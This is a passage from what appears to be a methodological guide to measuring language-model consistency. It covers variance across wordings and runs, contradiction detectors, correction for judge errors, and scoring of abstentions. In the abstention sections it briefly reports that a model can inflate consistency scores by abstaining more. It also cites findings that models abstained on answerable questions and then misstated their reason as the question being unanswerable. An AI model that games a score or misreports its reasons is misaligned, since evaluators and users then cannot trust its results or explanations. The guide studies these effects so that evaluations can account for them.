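Faghih and colleagues ran such a test on four models, with seven wordings per question and five runs per wording at temperature 0.7. They scored answers as right or wrong. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark, answers to different wordings disagreed more often than answers to the same wording. The exception was a model that got about 99% of the questions wrong, which left little room for disagreement. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, Qwen3 8B's answers disagreed in 6.6% of pairs with the same wording and 17.2%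 of pairs with different wordings. By the formula above, the average squared gap between wordings was 0.106, which corresponds to a typical gap of about 33 percentage points in the rate of correct answers. Because two different wrong answers count as agreement, the model's answers may vary more than this.

Results are harder to interpret when each wording is run only once. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) report in *Brittlebench* that meaning-preserving changes to the prompt account for up to half of the variance in a model's correctness. Because they used a single run, they describe this estimate as an upper bound on the effect of the changes themselves.

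A repeat effect can also understate how much a model's answers vary between runs. *ReasonBENCH* (2025) attributes only 1.2% of the variance to repeats in a comparison of reasoning strategies, and 0.6% in a comparison of models. But these figures only reflect whether one whole run does better or worse than another. If a model gets one question right and another wrong in the first run, and the reverse in the second, the two runs have the same average score. This variation would mostly end up in the quarter of the variance that the analysis leaves unexplained.

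Percentages can also mislead because high variance between runs shrinks the shares attributed to task and wording. Kunievsky and Evans (2026), in *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs*, gave five Llama and Gemma models 24 kinds of estimation task, such as a tax question with different incomes. They used 10 paraphrases per task and sampled 25 answers to each prompt. Changes in the task itself explained about 20% of the variance for the two small Llama models and about 50% for the three larger models. Wording also explained a higher share for the larger models, but this doesn't necessarily mean they were less consistent, because random variation between runs dominated the small models' answers and left little for wording to explain. A report should therefore give each part of the variance in its original units as well as its share.

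Run-to-run variation may be large for one set of questions and small for another, even when the average scores match. NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 summary of a statistical guide from the US standards institute, compares two tasks on which a group of models scored about 83%. The models' results on individual questions were more consistent for word problems about simple tables than for judging whether an argument is valid. Stronger models may also need less correction for sampling noise. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) found that models such as o4-mini answered reworded yes/no questions almost unanimously, while weaker ones such as Llama 3.1 came closer to an even split.

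### Whether variation between wordings is noise

Researchers disagree about how to treat the part due to wording. Potash subtracts it as noise, Kunievsky and Evans count it as a failure to understand what the user wants, and Faghih and colleagues treat it as a property of the model worth measuring. The right choice depends on the relation being tested.

In a test of paraphrase consistency, variation between wordings is the inconsistency the test should detect, and only variation between runs is noise. Averaging over wordings would erase the result. In tests of negation, implication or the law of total probability, the question is usually whether the model's judgments conflict for reasons other than phrasing, so the tester can average over both wordings and runs. A model like GLM may do fairly well on such a test, but if its noise comes from sensitivity to wording, the report should still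 list that sensitivity as a violation of paraphrase consistency.

Averaging over wordings can also hide conflicts that users would encounter. Suppose a model's residual is +0.5 under one wording and −0.5 under another, on every run. The average is zero, so the model appears coherent even though it is incoherent under both wordings. If a product will always use one template, the tester should measure the conflict under that template and average only over runs. If people will phrase their own questions, the average over wordings describes the model's general tendency, and the spread between wordings shows how far a single answer may differ from it.

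The wording part of the variance is meaningful only if the wordings ask the same thing in the same way. Messing tested five prompts for MMLU's multiple-choice questions, but one omitted the instruction to answer with a letter, and many of the replies to it were cut off. Wording contributed 2.7% of the variance of the average score with that prompt excluded, but would have contributed 70% if the prompt had been included and the cut-off replies marked wrong. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) uses 30 versions of each question, which combine three tones with ten persona descriptions. A persona can give a model a legitimate reason to answer differently, so the variation among these versions isn't due only to phrasing.

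The effect of rewording also depends on its kind. In Romanou and colleagues' tests, the most harmful typos and similar changes to words lowered Claude Opus 4.5's scores by an average of 6.5 percentage points across six benchmarks, whereas the most harmful paraphrases lowered them by only 0.4. Tests that use typos and tests that use fluent paraphrases therefore measure different things, and a single figure for "wording" would mix them.

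### How many runs to take

The number of runs needed depends on whether the result concerns one question or a whole set. For a single prompt, the standard error of a Yes-rate estimated from m runs is √(p(1 − p)/m), where p is the true rate. If p is 0.7, the standard error is 0.14 with 10 runs and 0.05 with 100. Showing that a model contradicts itself on one question therefore takes dozens of runs. If the tester picked the question because it produced a conflict, these should be new runs.

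For an average over many questions, new questions are usually worth more than repeated runs. With N questions and m runs of each, the variance of a simple average is

(item variance)/N + (run variance)/(N × m).

More runs reduce only the second term, while more questions reduce both. Messing found this in practice when estimating accuracy on MMLU. At every call budget, running each question three times produced 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as adding questions first and then wordings.

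A noise-corrected score needs more runs than a simple average, because the correction is itself uncertain. With true rates of 0.9 and 0.6, the corrected squared gap for one pair of prompts has a standard error of about 0.38 with two runs per prompt, 0.18 with five and 0.12 with ten. If the budget is 1,000 calls and all pairs have these rates, the standard error of the average is 0.024 with two runs on 250 pairs, 0.018 with five runs on 100 pairs, and 0.017 with ten runs on 50 pairs, so going from five runs to ten gains almost nothing. Real pairs also differ from each other, which is a reason to keep more of them. About five runs per prompt is therefore a reasonable starting point, with two as the minimum.

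If wording counts as noise, spreading a fixed number of calls over several wordings reduces the variance of the average more than repeating one wording. Suppose the standard deviation is 0.3 between wordings and 0.4 between runs of the same wording. Twelve runs of one wording give an average with a variance of 0.09 + 0.16/12 = 0.103. Six wordings with two runs each give 0.09/6 + 0.16/12 = 0.028. Twelve wordings with one run each would give a slightly lower variance, 0.021, but the tester couldn't then separate variation between wordings from variation between runs.

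A small trial will show whether these assumptions fit the model and questions being tested. The tester can also recompute the main result with one run, then two, and so on. *CogGym* (2026) reports this check for how well Gemma 4 26B's answers matched people's. Extra runs made the estimate steadier but did not change the conclusion. Such checks matter because estimates of a model's reliability usually rest on a few outputs per item at most, as Homan, Korn and colleagues note in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*.

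Refusals need separate handling because a model that refuses every time gives no usable answers, so its variance across runs is unknown, not zero. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* leaves the noise estimate undefined when fewer than two of ten runs produce a valid answer.

### Intervals and comparisons between models

An interval that reflects only repeated runs shows how much the score might change if the tester asked the same questions again. This is enough if the claim concerns only those questions. Usually the questions represent a larger group, such as all questions about animals, so the interval must also reflect how much the score might change if the tester chose different questions from that group.

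To obtain such an interval, the tester draws a new set of the same size from the original items, allowing repeats and keeping all the wordings and runs of each item together. The tester recomputes the score, including the noise correction, and repeats this a few thousand times. The interval spans the middle 95% of the scores. Constraints that share a question should stay together, since one odd answer can affect them all. Potash resampled cases rather than items. Some items supplied two cases that used the same direct answer, so the published intervals may be slightly too narrow.

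The choice of which sources of variation to include can change a ranking. The leaderboard for Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of AI agents that work through a command line, bases its intervals only on reruns of the same 89 tasks. Messing found that these intervals separate 4 of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. When he also included variation between tasks and between the software frameworks that run the agents, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

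When comparing two models, the tester should give both the same items and wordings and analyse the difference on each item. This largely cancels out the effect of items that are hard for both models. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) illustrates the gain with HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. If each model answers each problem once and only their average scores are compared, the difference must be about 11 percentage points to be statistically significant. Either pairing the results by problem or averaging over many runs lowers this to about 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

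Wang's advice to average over many runs and Messing's finding that repeated runs add little apply to different situations. Messing could add questions and was estimating accuracy, where variation between questions dominates. In a paired comparison on a fixed set of questions, much of that variation cancels, and most of what remains is variation between runs. Testers with a limited number of carefully checked constraints are in this second situation, so extra runs help them more.

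Potash used a paired test to compare the models' mean residual sizes. For each item, the test subtracts one model's residual size from the other's. If the models were equally coherent, each difference would be as likely to be positive as negative. The test therefore flips the signs at random 20,000 times and counts how often the average difference is at least as large as the real one. Seven models make 21 pairs, and some would differ by chance, so Potash multiplied each p-value by 21. After this correction, GPT-6.1 Sol was significantly more coherent than Grok 4.7, but Claude Opus 5.5 was not.

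This test uses only one wording per item and doesn't remove noise, so it cannot show whether Gemini's incoherence is more persistent than GLM's. To compare persistence, the tester would draw the same items for both models, recompute both persistent residuals in each draw, and form an interval for their difference.

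## Deciding whether two free-text answers contradict

The constraint alone determines which pairs of yes/no answers are violations, but with free text the tester must also decide how the two answers relate. A mistake in that decision leads the tester to either report a false violation or miss a real one.

### Four outcomes

The table shows four ways two answers to "Where is the Eiffel Tower?" can relate, and the label each pair would get under two common schemes.

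| Outcome | Answers | Same or different? | Contradiction or not? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer | "Paris", "In the French capital" | same | no contradiction |
| Compatible but different in detail | "Paris", "France" | different | no contradiction |
| Contradictory | "Paris", "Lyon" | different | contradiction |
| Unrelated | "Paris", "It is 330 metres tall" | different | no contradiction |

Suppose 100 pairs of answers include 60 that are the same, 25 that differ in detail, 10 that contradict each other and 5 that are unrelated. Labeling each pair "same" or "different" gives an inconsistency rate of 40%, which is too high because answers that differ in detail, such as "Paris" and "France", can both be right. Labeling each pair "contradiction" or "no contradiction" gives the correct 10%, but vague and irrelevant answers then count as passes. For example, a model that always answered "somewhere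 in Europe" would never contradict itself. Reporting the share of each of the four outcomes avoids both problems.

Some papers settle this choice in the judge's instructions without discussing it. *Consistency Is the Key* (2025), which looks for false statements by checking whether a model repeats the same facts, tells its judge that "Vancouver" and "Vancouver, British Columbia" agree. That rule suits a search for contradictions, but not a test of whether a model gives equally precise answers to two paraphrases of a question.

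### Preparing the answers

The tester should first turn each question and answer into a statement, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris", because whether "Paris" and "Lyon" conflict depends on the question. This also helps when a question has several correct answers, since "Albania" and "Bulgaria" look like a disagreement, but "Greece borders Albania" and "Greece borders Bulgaria" are clearly compatible. The statement must keep any hedge, because turning "possibly Paris" and "possibly Lyon" into flat claims would create a contradiction.

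Both statements should also have the same form. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (Hoche, Guimard and Franchi, 2026) compared full sentences such as "The capital of France is Paris" with the bare name "Paris". Across 1,000 such pairs, standard inference models gave an average similarity of only 0.27.

Long answers need to be split into separate claims. In *Privacy Washing*, Brackin (2026) searched privacy policies for promises that another part of the same policy undermines. Comparing whole passages produced many false alarms, partly because one passage can contain both promises and descriptions of practice. Splitting the text into statements of about 10 to 30 words removed these errors in the cases Brackin examined, though the paper gives no count. Each claim has to keep its conditions, because without the words "for new customers", for example, a special offer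 may seem to contradict the normal price.

Two answers with ten claims each produce 100 pairs, so testers often compare only claims that are similar in wording or topic. This filtering can discard real contradictions. When Brackin also sent the less similar pairs to the judges, the share of companies with at least one confirmed contradiction in the 2026 policies rose from 13.0% to 20.3%. Comparing claims in pairs also misses contradictions that appear only when three or more statements are combined.

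### Detectors that compare text or meaning

| Detector | Input | Output | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Two strings, ignoring case, punctuation and articles | Same or different | Different names for one thing count as different answers |
| Embedding similarity | Each answer separately | A similarity score | Opposite claims score as similar |
| Inference model | Two statements, in order | Probabilities of entailment, neutral and contradiction | Claims on related topics count as contradictory |
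| Two-way entailment clustering | A set of answers | Groups with the same meaning | Extra detail or wordiness splits a group |
| Language-model judge | The question, both answers and definitions of the labels | A label, often with a reason | The label depends on the choice of judge and the order of the answers |

Exact match treats "Federal Bureau of Investigation" and "the FBI" as different answers, an example from *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026). For short answers, though, a more complex detector isn't always better. *Anchor and Check* (2026) used agreement between answers to predict which ones were wrong. On two sets of short factual questions, replacing exact match with a small inference model made the predictions slightly worse for every method based on agreement. The inference model sometimes treated different answers as the same, and 8% of a sample of 200 pairs it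 had matched were clearly different.

An *embedding* is a list of numbers that represents a text. The tester computes one for each answer and measures the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. Contradictory answers can also have a cosine close to 1. Hoche and colleagues changed only the key fact in correct answers and found an average cosine of 0.91 between the correct and contradictory versions. In an example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), a long sentence about research grants had a similarity of 0.96 to a near-copy, and negating one of the two raised it to 0.98.

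These scores are high partly because people usually contradict a sentence by changing a word or two, but restate it by writing a new sentence. "The meeting has been cancelled" and "The meeting has not been cancelled" share five of their six distinct words. "We are no longer getting together" shares none with the first sentence, although it means much the same. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (2026) measured this overlap in naturally written text and found that it averaged about 0.72 for reversals and 0.06 for faithful restatements. A similarity threshold will therefore tend to accept the reversals and reject the restatements.

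Training can reduce this problem. Hoche and colleagues trained an embedding model that reads the question along with each answer. They used pairs of correct answers as examples of agreement, and pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer as examples of disagreement. The model improved existing uncertainty measures in 120 of 126 comparisons. However, the training treats all correct answers to a question as equivalent, so the model may give "Paris" and "France" similar embeddings.

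### Inference models and clustering

A *natural language inference* (NLI) model reads a premise and a hypothesis and labels the pair as entailment (if the premise is true, the hypothesis must be true), contradiction (it must be false) or neutral (it could be either). Running the model in both directions roughly distinguishes the four outcomes. Entailment both ways means that the answers are the same, and entailment one way means that one answer has more detail. Neutral both ways can mean that the answers are unrelated, or that each adds a different compatible detail.

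Some inference models rely on superficial cues. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) reports that a classifier given only the hypothesis gets 54.3% right on MNLI, a standard training set with three labels, where guessing would be right about a third of the time. The same classifier scored 65.5% on newly written pairs in the style of MNLI, where 39% of the contradictions contained a negation word, and 41.9% on new pairs written without such cues. A model that associates "not" with contradiction could wrongly flag "The museum closes on Mondays" and "The museum is not open on Mondays" as contradictory, which would be a serious fault in a test of negation.

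General language models may be less prone to this. *Math Natural Language Inference* (2025) replaced each hypothesis's premise with an irrelevant one, and four such models correctly labelled almost every hypothesis neutral.

Two-way entailment also provides a way to group many answers. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, measured uncertainty over meanings instead of wordings, in order to detect arbitrary false answers. The grouping procedure takes the answers one at a time and compares each with a member of every existing group. If the two entail each other, the answer joins that group. Otherwise it starts a new one. The *semantic entropy* is then

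−Σ p(g) log p(g),

where p(g) is the share of answers in group g. If seven of ten answers mean Paris and three mean Lyon, the entropy is 0.61, using natural logarithms. If the detector wrongly splits the seven into groups of four and three, it rises to 1.09.

Such splits can happen when one answer is longer. Hoche and colleagues paired brief correct answers, such as "It is Paris", with much longer answers that meant the same, and inference models gave the pairs an average similarity of only 0.29. But an audit in *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) found that 94% of the clustering was correct on short answers, and most errors involved wordy refusals. Even perfect clustering would only separate answers by whether they mean the same thing. "Paris" and "France" belong to different groups but don't contradict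 each other, so the number of groups doesn't show how many contradictions there are.

### Language-model judges

A judge can use the question and background knowledge to interpret both answers. One pair in Brackin's data was a promise not to share video data and a statement that the company shares usernames and email addresses with event hosts. The inference model gave the pair a contradiction score of 0.9997, but all three judges rejected it because the statements concern different data.

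In *LegalWiz*, Mantravadi, Dalmia and colleagues (2025) planted contradictions in synthetic legal documents and tested detectors on 100 pairs of statements, each pair from a single document. The published percentages imply that people labelled 38 pairs contradictory and 62 not contradictory. *Recall* is the share of real contradictions that the detector flags, and *precision* is the share of flagged pairs that are real contradictions.

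| Detector | Contradictions found | False alarms | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference model | 31 of 38 | 52 of 62 | 81.6% | 37.3% |
| GPT-4o as judge | 29 of 38 | 10 of 62 | 76.3% | 74.4% |
| Both combined | 34 of 38 | 4 of 62 | 89.5% | 89.5% |

The inference model flagged 82% of the contradictory pairs and 84% of the non-contradictory ones, so it failed to distinguish them on this set. It would probably do better on random pairs. The researchers built the set from the planted contradictions and every pair that any detector had flagged, so most of the non-contradictory pairs were ones a detector had already wrongly flagged. The set also leaves out contradictions that were neither planted nor flagged, so the measured recall may be too high.

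GPT-4o's recall was 88.2% for pairs from different documents, but its precision was only 31.9%. Answers from separate calls also lack a shared context, so a tester shouldn't assume that the better result for single documents applies to them.

The choice of judge can change the result. In Brackin's study, judges from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI labelled 6.5%, 13.0% and 16.4% of the same 293 pairs contradictory, respectively. A majority of the judges labelled 32 pairs contradictory, but all three agreed on only 12. The task leaves more room for interpretation than comparing "Paris" with "Lyon", because it includes promises that are misleading but not strictly false. Without human labels, there is no way to tell which judge was most accurate.

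On simpler pairs, judges agree with people more often. *Consistency Is the Key* compared GPT-4o's verdicts on facts from model answers against human labels. On 150 samples from each of three question sets, agreement ranged from 82.6% to 93%. Judging several answers together seems harder. In *How Well Do LLMs Reason with Noisy Evidence?* (2026), Qwen2.5 judges rated how much the answers in lists of five agreed in meaning. They gave the same rating as experts for 66 of 100 lists and were within one point for 91.

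### Correcting for judge errors

*Sensitivity* is another name for recall. *Specificity* is the share of non-contradictory pairs that the judge correctly leaves unflagged. The judge flags real contradictions at a rate equal to its sensitivity and other pairs at a rate of 1 − specificity, so

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate).

Solving for the true rate gives

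true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recommend it for language-model judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. If a judge with a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.95 flags 10% of pairs, the true rate is 0.05/0.80 = 6.25%. Out of 1,600 pairs, 100 would be contradictory, and the judge would flag 85 of those and 75 of the other 1,500. Nearly half of the 160 flagged pairs would therefore be false alarms.

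This judge overstates true rates below 25% and understates those above it. The error matters more as models improve. If the true rate fell from 6.25% to 1%, the observed rate would fall only from 10% to 5.8%, so a more than sixfold improvement would look like less than a twofold one.

The corrected rate also needs an interval that reflects uncertainty about the judge. Lee and colleagues give its approximate variance as

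[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − t)² c(1 − c)/m₀ + t² s(1 − s)/m₁] / (s + c − 1)².

Here p is the observed rate among n pairs, t is the corrected rate, s is sensitivity and c is specificity. People have labelled m₁ pairs as contradictory and m₀ as non-contradictory. With 2,000 test pairs and 100 human labels of each kind, the 95% interval around 6.25% is about ±5.3 percentage points. Almost all of this width comes from uncertainty about specificity, because most pairs are not contradictory. Labelling 180 non-contradictory and 20 contradictory pairs instead would narrow the interval to about ±4.3 points.

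Even a large test can depend on a few labels. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied the correction to GPT-5.4's verdicts on whether pairs of review comments were similar. On the human-labelled pairs, the judge had a sensitivity of 61/70 and a specificity of 91/94, so the estimated false-alarm rate is based on only three mistakes. The study used these figures in the correction for 65,704 other pairs.

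### When the correction fails

If the judge in the example flagged only 3% of pairs, the corrected rate would be −2.5%. This would mean either that chance had lowered the observed rate or that the judge makes fewer false alarms on these pairs than on the labelled ones. *Catching One in Five* (2026) points out that an observed rate of 0% is also uninformative without independent human labels, because a judge that misses every contradiction would produce the same result. The paper also warns that sensitivity measured on pairs of single claims doesn't apply to pairs of long answers.

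The correction also becomes unstable when Youden's J (sensitivity + specificity − 1) is close to zero. The formula divides by J, so a small J magnifies errors in the other numbers.

Comparisons between models are the most vulnerable to judge error. Suppose two models both have a true contradiction rate of 6.25%, but the judge's specificity is 0.95 on one model's short answers and 0.90 on the other's long ones. The judge will flag 10% of the first model's pairs and 14.7% of the second's. Correcting both rates with the judge's error rates on the first model's answers gives 6.25% and 12.1%, so the second model looks almost twice as inconsistent.

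Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found an even worse distortion when judges marked answers to biology questions as correct or incorrect. Gemma 3 12B was really 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. Mistral Large's raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and correcting both models' scores with shared error rates widened the gap to 33.0 points. The judge's J was 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's. Using separate error rates for each model gave an interval too wide to be useful.

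An alternative that Fiedler tested, called PPI++, starts from the human labels:

estimate = human rate in the sample + λ × (judge's rate on all pairs − judge's rate in the sample).

If people find contradictions in 7% of a labelled sample, the judge flags 11% of that sample and 10% of all pairs, and λ is 0.5, the estimate is 7% + 0.5 × (10% − 11%) = 6.5%. PPI++ chooses λ to minimise the variance. If the judge is useless, λ approaches zero and the estimate depends only on the human labels. In the biology comparison, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead but estimated its lead at 14.9 points, about three times the true size. Lee and colleagues add that such methods can be biased if the labelled sample differs from the test pairs, whereas the Rogan–Gladen correction remains valid if the judge's error rates stay the same.

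### Order, transitivity and shared errors

Contradiction is symmetric, so swapping the two statements shouldn't change the verdict. In *Math Natural Language Inference*, about a tenth of the models' contradiction verdicts failed this test. A tester can run both orders and send pairs with differing verdicts to a person. Counting a contradiction only when both orders give that verdict reduces false alarms but misses more real cases, so the tester should measure error rates for this combined rule rather than for a single call.

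If A means the same as B, and B the same as C, then A should mean the same as C. Language models used as judges break a similar rule when they compare quality. Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *TrustJudge*, asked models which of two responses was better, and the models often judged A tied with B and B tied with C, but not A tied with C. With Llama 3.1 70B as judge, 15.2% of the groups of responses contained this pattern or a circular preference. The rate may differ for judgements of meaning.

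Clustering usually compares a new answer with only one member of each group, so the groups can depend on the order of the answers. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) acknowledges that this shortcut assumes transitivity. Suppose a judge accepts "about 50" and "about 55" as the same, and "about 55" and "about 60", but not "about 50" and "about 60". If "about 55" comes first, all three join one group. If "about 50" comes first and represents its group, "about 60" starts another. Ten answers make only 45 pairs, so comparing every pair is often practical.

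A judge, like a validator, may make the same mistakes as the model being tested. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) found 38 items in one inference dataset on which all 32 judges disagreed with the human label. If the judges' errors were independent, fewer than one such item would be expected, though some of these items may simply be difficult. Adding more judges doesn't necessarily help. In the same paper, a majority vote of all 32 judges beat the best single judge on only one of three datasets.

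### Agreement when contradictions are rare

Researchers often validate a judge by reporting its raw agreement with people or its kappa, which corrects that agreement for chance. Both measures depend on how common contradictions are. The table shows results for the judge from the worked example, with a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.95, on three sets of pairs.

| True contradiction rate | Raw agreement | Kappa | Precision | Raw agreement if the judge never flags anything |
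|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90.0% | 0.80 | 94% | 50.0% |
| 6.25% | 94.4% | 0.63 | 53% | 93.8% |
| 1% | 94.9% | 0.24 | 15% | 99.0% |

When contradictions are rare, a judge that never flags anything can have the highest raw agreement. Kappa gives that judge 0, but it also understates how good the useful judge is. Brackin's judges had a kappa of 0.48 with each other, which the paper attributes partly to the low rate of contradictions. It also reports an adjusted figure of 0.78, which is twice the raw agreement minus one. This adjustment doesn't solve the problem, since a judge that never flags anything would score 0.98 on the last set in the table.

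Correlation can also mislead. Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025) point out in *Judge's Verdict* that a judge's scores can correlate perfectly with people's even when the judge is consistently too harsh or too lenient, which would distort a contradiction rate.

Sensitivity and specificity don't change just because contradictions become rarer. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend choosing a judge by the average of the two, called balanced accuracy. In their example, 8.3% of 1,000 items are violations. Judge A has a sensitivity of 0.76 and a specificity of 0.85, while judge B has 0.57 and 0.92. B has the higher raw accuracy (90% against 85%), but A has the higher balanced accuracy (81% against 75%). A true difference of 10 points between two models would appear as 6.1 points with A and 4.9 with B, because the measured difference is the true difference multiplied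 by J (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1). But A flags 19.6% of the items and B 11.6%, so B's raw rate is closer to the true 8.3%. Balanced accuracy is a good way to choose a judge for comparing models, but the tester must still correct the raw rates.

### Validating a judge on a human-labelled sample

The labelled pairs should come from the test itself, and the way the tester selects them affects the calculation. Suppose the judge has flagged 160 of 1,600 pairs, and people label 100 flagged and 100 unflagged ones, finding 53 contradictions in the first group and one in the second. Each flagged pair in the sample stands for 1.6 pairs and each unflagged one for 14.4, so the judge caught an estimated 85 contradictions and missed 14, for a sensitivity of about 85%. Without the weighting, the sensitivity would be overstated as 98% (53 out of 54). The weighted sample also gives the true rate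 of contradictions directly, at 99 out of 1,600, or 6.2%.

A tester can validate a judge as follows:

1. Define the four outcomes in writing, with examples of borderline cases such as a city and its country.
2. Draw pairs at random from every model in the comparison, including pairs that an earlier filter removed. Add extra flagged pairs if contradictions are rare, and record the weights.
3. Have at least two people label each pair independently, seeing the question but not the judge's verdict or the model's name. Show them the two statements side by side, since reviewers who read the full LegalWiz documents noticed a contradiction in only 43% of cases.
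4. Have a third person settle disagreements, and report how often the first two agreed on each outcome.
5. Use one part of the sample to improve the judge's prompt. Then fix the prompt, the model version and the rule for combining the two orders.
6. Run the judge on the rest of the sample, and calculate its sensitivity and specificity for each tested model, with intervals.
7. Report the raw and corrected contradiction rates. The interval for the corrected rate should come from resampling both the test items and the labelled pairs.
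8. If J is close to zero, or the sample is too small to show whether it differs between models, label more pairs or base the comparison on the human labels alone.

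## Abstentions and ambiguous questions

A model that answers Yes to one wording of a question and "I don't know" to another has not contradicted itself, because "I don't know" doesn't rule out Yes. "Cannot be determined" is a stronger reply because it means that the available information doesn't settle the question, which can be false. For example, if a prompt states that every sparrow is a bird and that Pip is a sparrow, a model that answers Yes to "Is Pip a bird?" but "Cannot be determined" to a paraphrase has given conflicting replies, because only one of them can be right about whether the premises settle the question.

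### Four kinds of missing answer

| Kind | Example | Can it conflict with a Yes? | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | "I can't give an opinion on abortion" | No | Count it separately |
| Ignorance | "I don't know" to "Did it rain in Leeds on 3 May 1911?" | No | Count it as an abstention |
| Indeterminacy | "Cannot be determined" to "Is Anna taller than Carl?", when the prompt says only that she is taller than Ben | Yes | Score it as an answer |
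| Parsing failure | A reply in which the software finds no answer | Unknown until someone reads it | Correct the parsing rule and process the reply again |

Refusals can remove a model from a comparison. In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Llama 3.1 8B declined under every prompt to say whether homosexuality and abortion are justifiable, and AceGPT-7B declined a question about national pride, so the researchers couldn't place either model on their map of cultural values.

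Parsing failures are often rare. Gu and Chen found no usable answer in 5 of Gemini 2.5 Flash's 1,750 replies and excluded them from both the accuracy and consistency scores. Excluding failures is harmless if they are few and scattered, but if most come from one relation, such as double negation, it removes the hardest cases.

Some definitions of abstention are too broad for a consistency test. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) includes replies that express uncertainty or add caveats in its definition. "Probably yes, though the records are incomplete" could then count as an abstention, even though it conflicts with an unqualified "No". A judge should therefore record the answer and the hedge separately.

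### Three scores for the same answers

Suppose a tester asks 100 pairs of paraphrased yes/no questions. The model answers both questions alike in 70 pairs and gives conflicting answers in 10. It abstains on one question in 15 pairs and on both in five. The tester can score these results in three ways:

- leave out every pair with an abstention: 70/80 = 87.5%
- treat abstention as an answer of its own, which matches only another abstention: (70 + 5)/100 = 75%
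- treat abstention as compatible with anything: (70 + 15 + 5)/100 = 90%

The first score measures consistency on the pairs that the model answered in full. It applies to the other 20 only if the model would have been equally consistent on them, which is doubtful if the model abstains mainly on hard questions. The second measures how often the model's behaviour stays the same when the wording changes. The third counts only conflicts between Yes and No as inconsistencies.

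A model can raise all three scores by abstaining more. The next table shows the results if it changes its replies only in the 10 conflicting pairs, or if it abstains on every question. *Coverage* is the share of pairs in which it answers both questions.

| Behaviour | Answered pairs only | Abstention as its own answer | Abstention compatible with anything | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original replies | 87.5% | 75% | 90% | 80% |
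| Abstains on one question in each conflicting pair | 100% | 75% | 100% | 70% |
| Abstains on both questions in each conflicting pair | 100% | 85% | 100% | 70% |
| Abstains on every question | undefined | 100% | 100% | 0% |

The second rule is the hardest to exploit, because the model gains only by abstaining on both questions. But it gives a perfect score to a model that never answers. Coverage shows when this happens, so reports should always include coverage and the four counts beside the score.

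If the original model had to answer every question, the 20 incomplete pairs might all agree or all conflict, so its consistency would be somewhere between 70% and 90%. Suppose a second model answers every question and is consistent in 84% of pairs. The original model has the higher rate on the pairs it fully answered (87.5%), but these results don't show which model would be more consistent if both had to answer every question.

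The second rule needs adjusting for relations other than paraphrase. For negation, two abstentions still match, so Gu and Chen's answer key leaves "Cannot be determined" unchanged when a question is negated. For implication, the replies needn't match, since someone who doesn't know whether an animal is a sparrow may still know that it is a bird. If the model abstains on the "if" part, the constraint doesn't apply. If it accepts the "if" part and answers "I don't know" to the "then" part, it has failed to draw a conclusion but hasn't contradicted itself.

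### Abstentions that the prompt causes

Offering models a way to abstain can change their answers. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave three models true/false logic questions with settled answers, then added "Unknown" as a third option. The models chose it 34.5% of the time on average, and their accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points. The same change had little effect on four-option tests of knowledge and reasoning. The answer format doesn't explain this difference, because relabelling the logic questions' options as A, B and C left the abstention rate almost unchanged.

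When Ling and colleagues removed the option to abstain and asked the skipped questions again, the models got about 66% right. The researchers conclude that the models could have answered but abstained anyway. This is true of only some of the questions, since guessing alone would give 50%. A model that knew about a third of the answers and guessed the rest would score about 66%.

Replacing the option "Unknown" with an irrelevant word such as "Cerulean" produced almost as many abstentions. One model wrote that it would use the word "as a placeholder for uncertainty". The experiment shows that the presence of a third option matters more than its name. It doesn't show that the models were certain, because an uncertain model could reasonably guess that an unexplained third option is for expressing uncertainty.

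A model's explanation for abstaining doesn't reliably show whether the model lacks the answer or the question has none. Ling and colleagues asked models whether they had abstained because they couldn't answer or because the question was unanswerable. The models gave the second reason 94.6% to 100% of the time, although every question had an answer. Repeating the prompt doesn't remove the problem either, since the models abstained again in all three reruns for 66.1% of these questions.

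A model's answers also depend on whether mistakes are penalized. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) gives an example in which a model answered wrongly 62.5% of the time when errors carried no penalty and 4.7% of the time when they did. Instructions about guessing should therefore be the same for every question in a set. Running a subset of the questions both with and without the option to abstain will show how many conflicts the abstentions hide.

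### Caution or inconsistency?

In CRTBench, Gu and Chen's benchmark of reworded logic questions, abstention had its largest effect on GPT-5.4. Without reasoning, the model answered "Cannot be determined" to 5 of the 250 quantifier questions (50 families about "all", "some" and "no"). With high reasoning effort, it gave that answer 119 times, and all 119 were wrong according to the answer key. The share of consistent families fell from 92% to 20%.

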